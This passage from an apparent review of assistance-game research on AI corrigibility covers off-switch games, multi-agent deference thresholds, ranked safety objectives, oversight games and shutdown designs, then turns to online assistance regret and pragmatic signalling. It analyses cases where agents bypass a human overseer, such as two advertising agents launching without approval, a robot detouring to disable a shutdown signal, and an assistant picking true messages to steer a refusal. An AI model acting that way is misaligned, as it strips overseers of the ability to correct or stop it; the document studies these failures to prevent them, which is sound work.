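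Their remedy is to let her answer that she can't compare two options, and to have the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. The assistant then prefers one move to another only if it is better under every function. A variant uses a looser rule that keeps any option that is best under at least one function. With a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives in this sense, whether or not the assistant is certain. Deferring isn't always best, however, because acting at once may be incomparable with it, and the theorem does not determine what the assistant does in that case. The researchers assume that it takes no action. They expect it to defer more often in practice, since several functions are harder to learn than one.

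### Whether people have a utility function to learn

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) raises a more radical objection, that the thing an assistance game tries to learn does not exist. It makes the same objection to RLHF and other methods. The argument relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks all of them. If Berlin is right, no such ranking captures what people value, and more data would not help, because there is no correct set of weights to discover. An assistance game that assumes a utility function and estimates it therefore makes a substantive claim about values, though the assumption is presented as a modelling choice.

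Incomplete preferences seem to be the best reply. The mathematics of assistance games does not depend on a single scale, and an assistant that learns several utility functions can represent a conflict between liberty and safety without resolving it. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement, but argues that it only postpones the problem, because the assistant must eventually act. It can apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily among the remaining options, or ask the human each time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

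This is a real difficulty for an assistant that is supposed to act by itself for long periods, because it will meet conflicts that nobody has settled. It matters less if the goal is only that the assistant let people stop it, since handing hard conflicts back to them is close to what the designers wanted.

But the reason for handing these decisions back is no longer the one in the 2017 theorem, where the assistant defers because the human knows which option is better. If neither option is better, she has no such knowledge, and her answer makes the choice rather than reporting which option is better. One can reasonably think that such decisions are hers to make, but that is a claim about her authority, which the payoffs in these games don't represent. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, she keeps the status quo whenever the new option isn't clearly better, so deferring to her in a real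 conflict usually means changing nothing.

Spizzirri's broader objection is that any fixed description of a value such as consent will become outdated, because the value's meaning can shift as people come to rely on AI systems. An assistant in an assistance game keeps learning, but the set of possible goals is fixed and the goal it is learning never changes. Learning several utility functions does not help with this problem.

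The "non-Archimedean utilities" in Benavoli and colleagues' title concern a preference that people would not want the assistant to trade off at all, which is that it should obey an order to shut down. Suppose the assistant scores 10 for obeying and 6 for each extra task it could finish by ignoring the order. It obeys if one task is at stake but not if two are. If the number of tasks is unlimited, enough of them will outweigh any finite score for obedience. An infinite score would make all obedient options equally good, so the assistant couldn't choose sensibly among them.

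Their solution is a lexicographic ranking. The assistant compares options by obedience first and considers the value of the task only to break ties, so no number of finished tasks can outweigh an order. The researchers acknowledge that strict priorities are awkward under uncertainty. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier, because the order is clear and designers can plan for what follows, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. Under this rule, the assistant obeys a shutdown order even if it is certain of everything else, and its uncertainty affects only ordinary decisions about when to ask.

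### How much uncertainty is enough

For a human with a single scale of value who makes mistakes, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found a simple condition for when an assistant defers. The assistant believes that an action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a high β means more error, as in the 2017 paper. Waiting is then at least as good as acting or switching off exactly when

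|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

The 2017 paper gave a formula for the gain from waiting, but the formula did not reduce to a condition this simple. The derivation has four steps.

1. Take μ to be zero or more, so the best alternative to waiting is to act. Waiting differs from acting only when the human blocks the action, so the gain from waiting is

   Δ = −E[U / (1 + exp(U/β))].

2. Split the fraction into two factors:

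   U / (1 + exp(U/β)) = exp(−U/2β) · W(U), where W(U) = U / (exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β)).

3. Multiplying a normal density by exp(−U/2β) gives a positive constant times another normal density. The new one has the same σ, but its mean is lower by σ²/(2β). So Δ is a negative constant times the average of W under a normal distribution with mean μ − σ²/(2β).
4. W is an odd function, meaning that W(−U) = −W(U), and it has the same sign as U. Its average is therefore positive, zero or negative according to whether the new mean is. So waiting gains when μ is below σ²/(2β), ties when they are equal and loses when μ is above it.

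If μ is negative, the best alternative to waiting is to switch off. The human is as likely to allow an action worth −U as to block one worth U, so the gain from waiting is the same for μ and −μ, and the condition applies to |μ|.

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the threshold is 4/2 = 2, so the assistant waits if it estimates the action's expected value, μ, to be between −2 and 2. At μ = 2, it believes there is a 16% chance that the action is harmful. If μ is higher, it acts without asking. Doubling β halves the threshold to 1, while doubling σ raises it to 8. As the assistant learns from experience, σ falls, and the range in which it defers shrinks in proportion to σ². At σ = 0.5 and β = 1, it waits only if μ is between −0.125 and 0.125.

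### Several assistants and one human

Agrawal and colleagues derived the threshold to study whether assistants still defer when one human oversees several of them. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already extended the off-switch game to more than one agent. Agrawal and colleagues say its results cover only two special cases, one in which two agents share the same simple beliefs and one with an attacker and a defender.

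In the newer game, each agent controls one action and can take it, wait for approval or switch itself off. The agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. They all receive the same payoff, but they may have different beliefs about what it will be, and each knows what the others believe. The human knows the true values but makes the usual errors when picking among the options the agents leave open.

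Agrawal and colleagues define corrigibility in terms of what the agents prefer:

- An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are switched off, it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching itself off.
- A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium, and in every Nash equilibrium each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other moves.

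In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own move. The definition considers only equilibria in which nobody randomises.

Suppose two actions are worth u₁ and u₂ alone and u₁ + u₂ together. If both agents wait, the human can allow neither action, only the first, only the second, or both, with probabilities proportional to 1, exp(u₁/β), exp(u₂/β) and exp((u₁ + u₂)/β). The last term is the product of the middle two, so the human's choice is equivalent to two separate decisions, one about each action. The second action therefore adds the same amount to the payoff whatever the first agent does, and cannot change which of the first agent's moves is best. If each agent would defer when alone, both defer together. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents and any beliefs.

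Deference can break down when the effects are not additive. In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, the firm spends 40% of its budget on the first and 60% on the second, so the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The threshold for a lone agent is 0.5, so both are individually corrigible. The table gives the payoff each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first.

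| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | **−0.10, 0.10** | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without approval. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting, because its expected payoff would be −0.18. Both launching is the only equilibrium, although each agent's expected payoff is much higher if both wait.

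Each agent bypasses the manager because, if it waits, she may run only the other campaign. Agent 1 expects campaign 2 to lose money, so it launches its own campaign to keep at least 40% of the budget out of campaign 2.

The threshold explains this precisely. When the other agent is certain to act, what matters is the difference that an agent's own action makes to the total, which Agrawal and colleagues call its marginal contribution. For agent 1, this is

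(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂.

Agent 1 believes that this has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The threshold is now 0.32/2 = 0.16, so agent 1 launches. Agent 2 also launches, because its mean is 0.576 and its threshold is 0.36. This can happen even if neither agent is close to bypassing the manager when alone. If each valued its own campaign at 0.35 and the other's at −0.35, both launching would still be an equilibrium.

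The agents in this example disagree sharply about each other's campaigns, but the group can fail even if they agree. Suppose that running both actions adds a bonus of 0.15, making them worth u₁ + u₂ + 0.15 together, and that both agents believe each action alone is worth 0.4 on average, again with σ = 1 and β = 1. Alone, each agent would wait, because 0.4 is below 0.5. If the other acts, the marginal contribution rises to 0.55, so acting is better than waiting. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium, and the group is not corrigible.

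Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for many other ways of combining the two values, including taking the larger or the smaller, and plan to publish those results in a longer version. They suggest that communication or binding commitments might help the agents coordinate on waiting. This seems likely in the advertising example, since both would prefer that outcome.

All of these failures depend on the human making errors. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting could not be worse than launching or switching off, whatever the other agent did, because it only adds to her options. In the advertising example, once β falls below 0.625, agent 2 would rather leave its campaign to her, so both agents launching is no longer an equilibrium.

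## Deference that does not rest on uncertainty, 2025 to 2026

In nearly all the games described so far, the assistant defers only when it expects deferring to raise the payoff. In several proposals from 2025 and 2026, deference does not depend on this expectation. Most give the assistant a direct reason to keep the off switch working that would hold even if the assistant were certain what the human wanted.

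### Five objectives in order of priority

Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University keeps the partially observable off-switch game but changes what the assistant wants. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, released in July 2025, the assistant can also send the human a message before she decides. It has five separate utilities, from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. Deference, U₁, is +1 if the assistant waits for the human's decision and −1 if it acts without her or switches itself off.
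2. Switch access, U₂, is zero if the assistant's move leaves the chance that the switch works unchanged, and negative otherwise.
3. Truthfulness, U₃, is +1 if everything the assistant tells her is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, U₄, is zero if events leave a list of side goals as achievable as before, and falls towards −1 the more they change.
5. Usefulness, U₅, is the ordinary task payoff, which lies between −B and B.

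The assistant maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. Each weight is larger than the next, and three gaps must be wide enough:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

Here |c| is the size of the smallest impact penalty that can occur. In the File Deletion Game, B is 5. If |c| is 1, weights of 50, 30, 25, 20 and 1 meet all three conditions. By waiting instead of acting, the assistant then gains 100 points on deference and loses at most 50 on truthfulness, 20 on impact and 10 on the task. Finite weights are enough because the task payoff has a limit.

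Theorem 1 shows that in a single-round game, every optimal policy waits regardless of what the assistant has observed, leaves the switch working, does not lie and has no impact on the side goals. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. These properties match four of the five criteria for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015: the system shuts down when asked, does not prevent shutdown, does not cause it, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. The fifth criterion, that any new agents the system creates are also corrigible, requires a game with more than one round.

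The theorem does not assume that the assistant is uncertain or that the human is rational. It can do without these assumptions because U₁ directly rewards the assistant for waiting, so the proof only has to show that the lower-priority objectives cannot outweigh that reward. Nayebi contrasts the design with RLHF, which merges all norms into one learned score. His utilities are also combined into one number, so the protection comes from the gaps between the weights rather than from keeping the objectives separate.

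Nayebi also says that the design avoids the reversals under unequal information, in which telling the human more made the assistant wait less. This is correct, because the assistant always waits, whatever either player knows. But the human then learns nothing from its requests, so the pair loses the benefit that selective requests gave them in the two-number game, unless messages make up the difference.

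In the File Deletion Game, the assistant would only have to report truthfully which kind of code it had written. Usefulness gives it a reason to do so, but low impact ranks above usefulness, and the impact depends on what the human decides after reading the message. The proof assumes that the assistant can always find a true message that leads to no impact. If approving the action would disturb the side goals more than refusing it, the assistant has a reason to pick true statements that make the human refuse.

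### Learned objectives and longer games

A real assistant would have to learn these utilities and would not plan perfectly. Nayebi therefore limits the probability that it acts or switches off without asking, lies, or has an avoidable impact:

Pr(failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4ε_model) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

ε_plan is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, and ε_model is the largest error in its learned score. The three Δs measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the three conditions. For the weights above they are 20, 20 and 10, so the second bracket is 0.2. If both errors are 0.02, the chance of failure is at most 2%.

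The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every situation. A network can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in rare cases, and an assistant that maximises the learned score will tend to seek out cases where that score is too high.

In the version with many rounds, the assistant can create sub-agents, which inherit its utilities, and a failure now may bring rewards later. The proof allows for the worst case by requiring each Δ to exceed

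2Mγ/(1 − γ),

where M is the largest score possible in one round and γ is the discount factor. No choice of weights satisfies this when γ is one half or more. Nayebi puts the limit at one third in the best case, but he considers the weights one at a time. Raising α₄ means raising the three weights above it as well, which increases M. Taking this into account, the conditions can hold together only when γ is below 1/11, so that a reward one round away counts for less than a tenth of a reward now.

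For higher values of γ, he suggests clipping the rewards. But clipping every round to the same range limits the benefit of waiting as well as the later rewards, so it cannot satisfy the condition when γ is one half or more. The bound also loosens quickly, multiplying the errors by more than 16,000 after five rounds at γ = 0.09. An assistant that earns a bonus for waiting in every round might still wait reliably over a long task, but the theorem does not establish this for one that plans far ahead.

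### Corrigible without being beneficial

In the 2017 theorem, the assistant defers because waiting is better for the human. Nayebi argues that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, and gives an example of each without the other.

- An action is worth −2 and switching off is worth −1. The assistant always asks, and a careless human always approves. The assistant is fully corrigible, and the result is −2.
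- An action is worth a small positive amount and switching off is worth 0. The assistant disables the switch and acts at once. The human gains, but the assistant is not corrigible.

The first example makes its point too easily because no assistant could have achieved a positive result, but the point still holds if switching off is worth 0. The example also shows an awkward feature of the design. Because U₁ penalises the assistant for switching itself off, an assistant that can see its plan is disastrous must still propose it to the human and carry it out if she agrees.

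Nayebi connects the two properties by adding conditions from earlier work by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. The human must be vigilant, meaning that she always refuses when her information makes the action look worse than switching off. Switching off must also be worth at least zero on average. Under these conditions, the five utilities guarantee an expected task payoff of zero or more. This guarantee is weak, since even a silent assistant that always waits in the File Deletion Game meets it, though it earns less than it could. In the game with many rounds, the guarantee of benefit applies only if the expected task payoff of every safe round is at least B, its largest possible value. This requirement excludes practically every real case.

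### Choosing when to ask

*The Oversight Game*, released in October 2025 by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford, describes a game between a human and an already trained agent. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses whether to act or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The approach does not involve ranking objectives or learning what the human wants.

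| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Assistant asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

As in the off-switch game, the human cannot stop an action that the assistant takes without asking. The main theorem covers the case where the assistant switches from asking to acting in a single state while the human's policy stays the same. Under two conditions, if the switch does not lower the assistant's value, it does not lower the human's either.

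The game must be a Markov potential game. This means that there is a function Φ of both players' policies such that, when a player changes only its own policy, its value changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each player's value is then Φ plus a private term that only the other player's policy can affect. The human's private term must also not fall when the assistant asks less, so she does not benefit from being asked for its own sake.

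Suppose the assistant gains 3 by acting instead of asking. Its private term depends only on the human's policy, which has not changed, so Φ must have risen by 3. The human therefore gains at least 3, because her private term cannot fall.

Nearly all of the safety comes from the conditions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, which Overman and Bayati acknowledge makes the result straightforward. They also cover the case where each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ, in which the human's loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in their gridworld experiment.

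In their experiments, Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small amounts for asking and overseeing. The reward doesn't include the value of the task, but the designer has to specify which actions are unsafe. They prove that if any pair of policies is completely safe, then one such pair uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without making the pair unsafe.

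Never asking and never overseeing is also a Nash equilibrium, even when the assistant is heading for disaster. If the human always trusts, asking lowers the assistant's payoff and changes nothing, so the assistant does better to act. If the assistant always acts, the human likewise gains nothing by overseeing. The learning method converges to an equilibrium in games of this kind, but that equilibrium may not be safe.

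In practice, the agent and the simulated human learned to act safely. The researchers trained the agent to cross a grid, then put lava at three places on its route. The human could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Both players began by intervening about half the time, which let them discover that asking and overseeing worked together. The share of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the intervention rate settled at 28%.

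In a second experiment, two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the assistant and the human in scenarios with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the assistant asked 99.4% of the time in risky states and 3.9% of the time in safe ones. The scenarios had fixed harm probabilities and penalties, and no people took part. The experiment therefore shows that two learners can coordinate, but not that a person would stay attentive.

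### Goals that accept or seek shutdown

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the off-switch theorem needs an AI that already tries to maximise a human's utility, which is hard to build. Hudson's method instead converts almost any goal into a version under which the AI accepts shutdown and other changes.

The agent is first given the option to refuse an order without loss, so it has no reason to take extra steps to prevent one. The method then changes the reward for each action to the value that action would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused all orders, plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts them. The agent maximises this reward one step at a time.

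Suppose a robot's direct route to a target passes a place where it may receive an order to shut down. The route is worth 10 if the robot refuses the order and 6 if it accepts. A detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 8. Under the original goal, the robot takes the direct route and refuses the order. Under the new goal, the direct route is worth 10 if the robot refuses and 10 + δ if it accepts, while the detour is worth at most 8 + δ. The robot therefore takes the direct route and obeys any order it receives.

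Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not include its own survival as an end in itself, with no loss of performance before an order arrives. The agent looks only one step ahead at its new reward, so the rewards of later rounds cannot outweigh the bonus for accepting, although they might in Nayebi's game. But the method does not make the agent ask for approval, so someone has to notice the problem and send the order.

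People may fail to shut down a dangerous AI because they misjudge it or want to keep benefiting from it. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (July 2026), Conitzer therefore proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and its useful task secondary. The AI would sit in a weak inner sandbox, with an easily reached off switch just outside it and a much stronger sandbox around both. An AI too weak to reach the switch would do its task, while one approaching dangerous abilities would break out and switch itself off. Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous AI under four conditions: for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox; developers first test an AI between those two levels; that AI presses the switch at once; and the developers then stop building stronger ones. He calls these assumptions strong, and he worries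 that developers would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and continuing.

### What each approach gives up

The File Deletion Game can illustrate the choice between an assistant that maximises the payoff and one that always waits. The table adds a case in which the assistant is wrong about one payoff, believing that legacy code on version 2.0 is worth −1 when it is worth −20. The human knows the true values and draws the right inference from a request.

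| What the assistant does | Its payoffs are correct | One payoff is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Runs legacy code unasked, waits on modern code | 7/4 | −3 |
| Always waits, says nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Always waits, reports the kind of code | 2 | 2 |

Silent deference forgoes 3/4 when the assistant is right and prevents a loss of 3 when it is wrong. This is the best argument for strict priority, because an assistant that uses its own beliefs to decide whether to defer may bypass people just when those beliefs are wrong. Garber and colleagues, whose assistant maximises the payoff, also conclude that designers must weigh higher payoffs against keeping the incentive to defer.

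Defenders of assistance games can reply that a rule of always asking uses up the human attention it depends on. Someone who has to approve every action will probably start approving without looking, which makes her the careless human in Nayebi's example. An assistant that counts her time as part of the payoff asks less often and might get better answers. This reply is convincing for everyday work, where most actions are harmless and easy to undo. It is weaker for rare actions that could do permanent damage, where a few unnecessary questions do little harm by comparison.

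They can also reply that strict priority does not remove the problem of specifying the right objective. Designers still have to define waiting, truth and impact, and training has to make the assistant follow those definitions in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that training that rewards deference may well produce a stable disposition to defer, but it is unclear whether that disposition generalises. Still, it is much easier to check whether an assistant has waited for approval than whether it has understood everything a person values.

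A designer could combine the two approaches by giving strict priority only to orders, as in the ranking from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The assistant must then neither block a shutdown order nor trigger one itself. This takes much less of the human's time than asking about every action, but it protects only the orders she gives. The assistant in the File Deletion Game could still run legacy code without asking.

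## Algorithms with guarantees and one-round planning, July 2026

An assistant has to work out what the human wants and how to help her, which rules about when to defer do not cover. AssistanceZero does this with a learned search, but nobody knows how far its play falls short of the best possible. Two papers from July 2026 study restricted versions of the game in which they can prove how good an efficiently computed strategy is. One divides play into separate one-step rounds, and the other covers games in which a single human action can reveal the goal.

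### A game of separate rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Russell, presented their work at the ICML conference. In their "online" assistance game, a human and an assistant play T rounds. Before play starts, nature fixes a goal for every round, chosen from N possible goals. Each round has three steps:

1. The human sees the goal for this round and chooses one of M_H actions.
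2. The assistant sees her action but not the goal, and chooses one of M_A replies.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the action, the reply and the goal.

The goal can change from round to round, and no state of the world carries over. The assistant sees the reward it earned but not what another reply would have earned.

A joint policy consists of a rule that gives the human's action for each goal and a rule that gives the assistant's reply to each action. The paper measures success by "assistance regret":

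regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed joint policy) − (total reward the players earned).

The best policy is chosen with hindsight, and α is between 0 and 1. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually exceeds α times the best policy's average or gets arbitrarily close to it.

In a small example with two goals, two actions and two replies, suppose a person wants soup on half of all evenings and salad on the other half. She chops tomatoes or slices bread, and then a robot makes one of the two dishes. Tomatoes are slightly more useful than bread for both dishes.

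| Her action, then the robot's dish | She wants soup | She wants salad |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes, soup | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Tomatoes, salad | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Bread, soup | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bread, salad | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If she acts as if she were alone, she chops tomatoes every evening. The robot learns nothing from this, and the average reward is 0.65 whichever dish it makes. If tomatoes mean soup and bread means salad, she gives up 0.2 on salad evenings, but the average rises to 0.9. The opposite code is just as good. But if she uses one code and the robot uses the other, the average falls to 0.2, so the players have to find a good code and settle on the same one.

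### Choosing a set of replies

The kitchen game has only 16 joint policies, but a game with ten goals, ten actions and ten replies has 10²⁰, too many to check one by one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first simplify the search by fixing the assistant's replies. The human's rule is then easy to find, because for each goal she picks the action that leads to the best result, so the search only has to cover the possible replies.

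A plan for the replies is a set of pairs, each a human action and a reply to it, with at most one pair per action. This restriction is a matroid constraint. In a matroid, any subset of an allowed set is also allowed, and a smaller allowed set can always add some item from a larger one and remain allowed.

For a given goal, the set's value is the highest reward among its pairs, because the human can pick the action that leads to it. This makes the value submodular, meaning that a pair adds less when the set already contains more. In the kitchen example, "bread, salad" has an average value of 0.45 by itself. Adding it to "tomatoes, soup" raises the average value from 0.65 to 0.9, a gain of only 0.25.

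The algorithm builds on *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (2023). It lets a pair belong partly to the set, with a weight between 0 and 1. This turns the choice into a smooth problem that standard learning methods can handle. The algorithm then rounds the weights at random to get an actual set of replies.

Rounding loses some of the value. Suppose any one of k pairs would satisfy a goal, each pair uses a different human action, and each has weight 1/k. The weights add up to 1, so the goal counts as fully satisfied in the smooth problem. But random rounding misses all k pairs with probability (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is 25% for two pairs and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as k grows. The algorithm can therefore guarantee a fraction α = 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

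Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks k sets from a collection to cover as many elements as possible. Each element becomes a goal and each set becomes a reply. A reply earns 1 if its set contains the goal and 0 otherwise. The human has k actions that serve only as signals. Since k signals can lead to at most k different replies, finding the best signaling strategy means finding the best k sets. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. So assistance games are hard to solve exactly even when nothing carries over between rounds and the players have no conflict of interest.

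The guarantee is weak for an easy game. In the kitchen, 63% of the best average is 0.57, less than the 0.65 that a robot gets by making soup every evening and ignoring the human, so the guarantee alone does not ensure that the robot gains anything by taking the human into account. The algorithm might do far better than its guarantee, and one can solve this game exactly by checking four sets of replies.

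### Learning the same code

So far, a single planner has chosen both players' rules. In the version with separate players, the human runs the planner's algorithm privately and carries out her half of its plan. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action to find the reply that currently earns the most. It has to learn new replies whenever her plan changes, so the method needs a human whose plan rarely changes and an assistant that adapts quickly.

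With this method, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 3/4. If the players share a code for announcing new plans, it grows roughly as the square root of T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. To halve the average regret per round, the players need about 16 times as many rounds without the code and four times as many with it.

The human announces a new plan by playing a random string of actions that both players agreed on beforehand, then spelling out the new replies. With ten actions, ten replies and a million rounds, each announcement takes 22 rounds, during which she is not pursuing her goal. Two computer programs could do this, but it is hard to imagine a person doing it. Even without this signalling code, the guarantee covers only a human who follows the prescribed algorithm. Unlike the human, the assistant needs to know only its own options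 and the reward after each round, though in practice the user would probably have to supply that reward.

The bounds are also loose. With their unstated constants set to 1, and with ten actions and ten replies, the first bound gives no useful guarantee until the players have played more than 100 trillion rounds. The bound with the code requires several billion. These are worst-case figures, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues accept that the dependence on the number of actions may be improvable. They report no experiments, so it is unknown how fast the players would learn in practice.

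The guarantee also requires the goals to be fixed in advance. Suppose nature instead picks each goal after seeing the earlier rounds, and the human has N − 1 signals for N goals. In a simple guessing game of this kind, nature can hold the players to an average of one half, while the best fixed code would have earned at least (N − 1)/N. With five or more goals, 63% of that is more than one half, so the guarantee fails. What real users want may well depend on what an assistant did last time, but they aren't trying to defeat it.

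### Teaching through actions

People can often understand each other without practising a code, because each can reason about why the other acted. An action is "pedagogic" if the person chooses it partly to inform, and an interpretation is "pragmatic" if it takes this into account. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) brought both ideas from cognitive science into assistance games.

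In one cooking example, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects her to act as if it already knew the recipe fails to infer the right one. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup. In a simulated game with four recipes and a fairly rational human, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard inverse reinforcement learning. With a very error-prone human, the figures fell to 29% and 24%.

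Computing these strategies still took too long for larger problems, because the human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses her actions.

### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, at Princeton, looked for games in which a robot can do this reasoning quickly enough to use it while running. Their method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, plans as if the robot will know the goal for certain after the human's next action. It also stops reasoning about the other player after four levels:

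1. a human who acts as if she were alone;
2. a literal robot, which assumes it is watching that human;
3. a pedagogic human, who chooses the action that gets the best result from the literal robot;
4. a pragmatic robot, which assumes it is watching the pedagogic human.

In the paper's example, a human and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. One shape, here called "wide", needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other, "tall", needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

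| Human's block, then robot's block | Wide | Tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | +2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | +2 |
| Top, side | 0 | +2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the probability that the robot initially gives to the wide shape. A rational human acting alone always starts at the side if she wants the wide shape, and does so half the time if she wants the tall one. When the literal robot sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule therefore raises its probability for the wide shape only to

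2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and finishes the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an "inference ceiling", because assuming a more rational human cannot raise it. Whenever b is below one third, nothing the human does will get her the wide shape.

The pedagogic human takes the literal robot's response into account. The method models that robot as slightly random, so that even unlikely responses affect her choice. With b at 0.2 and the paper's usual setting for the randomness, a block at the side leads the literal robot to place its own at the side 34% of the time. A block on top leads it to place its own on top 12% of the time. Her expected payoffs are then:

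| Human's block | She wants wide | She wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She places her block at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one. The pragmatic robot works this out, so when she places a block at the side, it infers that she wants the wide shape and puts its own block there too. Unlike the kitchen players, she and the robot don't need practice to agree on what a move means, because both start from what a person would do alone.

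### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal policy pair for the whole game if the game is "action-separable". This requires that:

- the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal are different from her best actions for every other goal;
- signalling costs nothing, so after any of these actions the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

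The proof is that the robot knows the goal after the human's action, and no pair of strategies can do better than one with full knowledge. The algorithm checks both conditions and takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

The second condition excludes much of what made assistance games interesting. The kitchen game fails it because bread has to be the signal for one of the two goals, which gives up 0.2, and the office-supplies game of 2016 fails it for the same reason. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the games in which an action only narrows down the goal.

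They call the pragmatic robot "corrigible" because the human can communicate and achieve any of the goals, whatever the robot believed at first. An earlier Princeton senior thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), describes the robot as "responsive to correction". This sense of "corrigible" is narrower than the usual one because the game has no off switch and the robot moves after the human, so she cannot veto its move. The robot follows her correction because it takes her action as evidence of her goal. If her real goal is not on the list, the robot will misread her.

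### How careful the human has to be

The paper's experiments are calculations for the block game, with no human participants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac varied the robot's starting belief and β, which is how rational the robot assumes the human to be (here a higher β means more rational). As β rises, the literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's belief approaches certainty.

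The β required depends on the robot's starting belief. By the paper's formulas, the pragmatic robot switches to the wide shape at a β of about 2.7 if it starts with a 20% belief in that shape, but needs a β of about 270 if it starts at 1%, which the paper also plots. In the 1% case, the literal robot is so sure of the tall shape that someone who wants the tall shape loses only 0.017 by placing her block at the side. To switch, the pragmatic robot has to assume that she would make this mistake no more than about 1% of the time. The proof avoids this problem by assuming perfect rationality.

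People may also not be signalling at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that in any game with a shared payoff, a pragmatic robot with a human who acts as if alone does no better than any of the other three pairings. In the block game with b at 0.2 and rational players, the average payoffs are:

| | Human acts as if alone | Human signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
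| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does badly with the first human because she sometimes starts the tall shape at the side, and the robot then builds the wide one.

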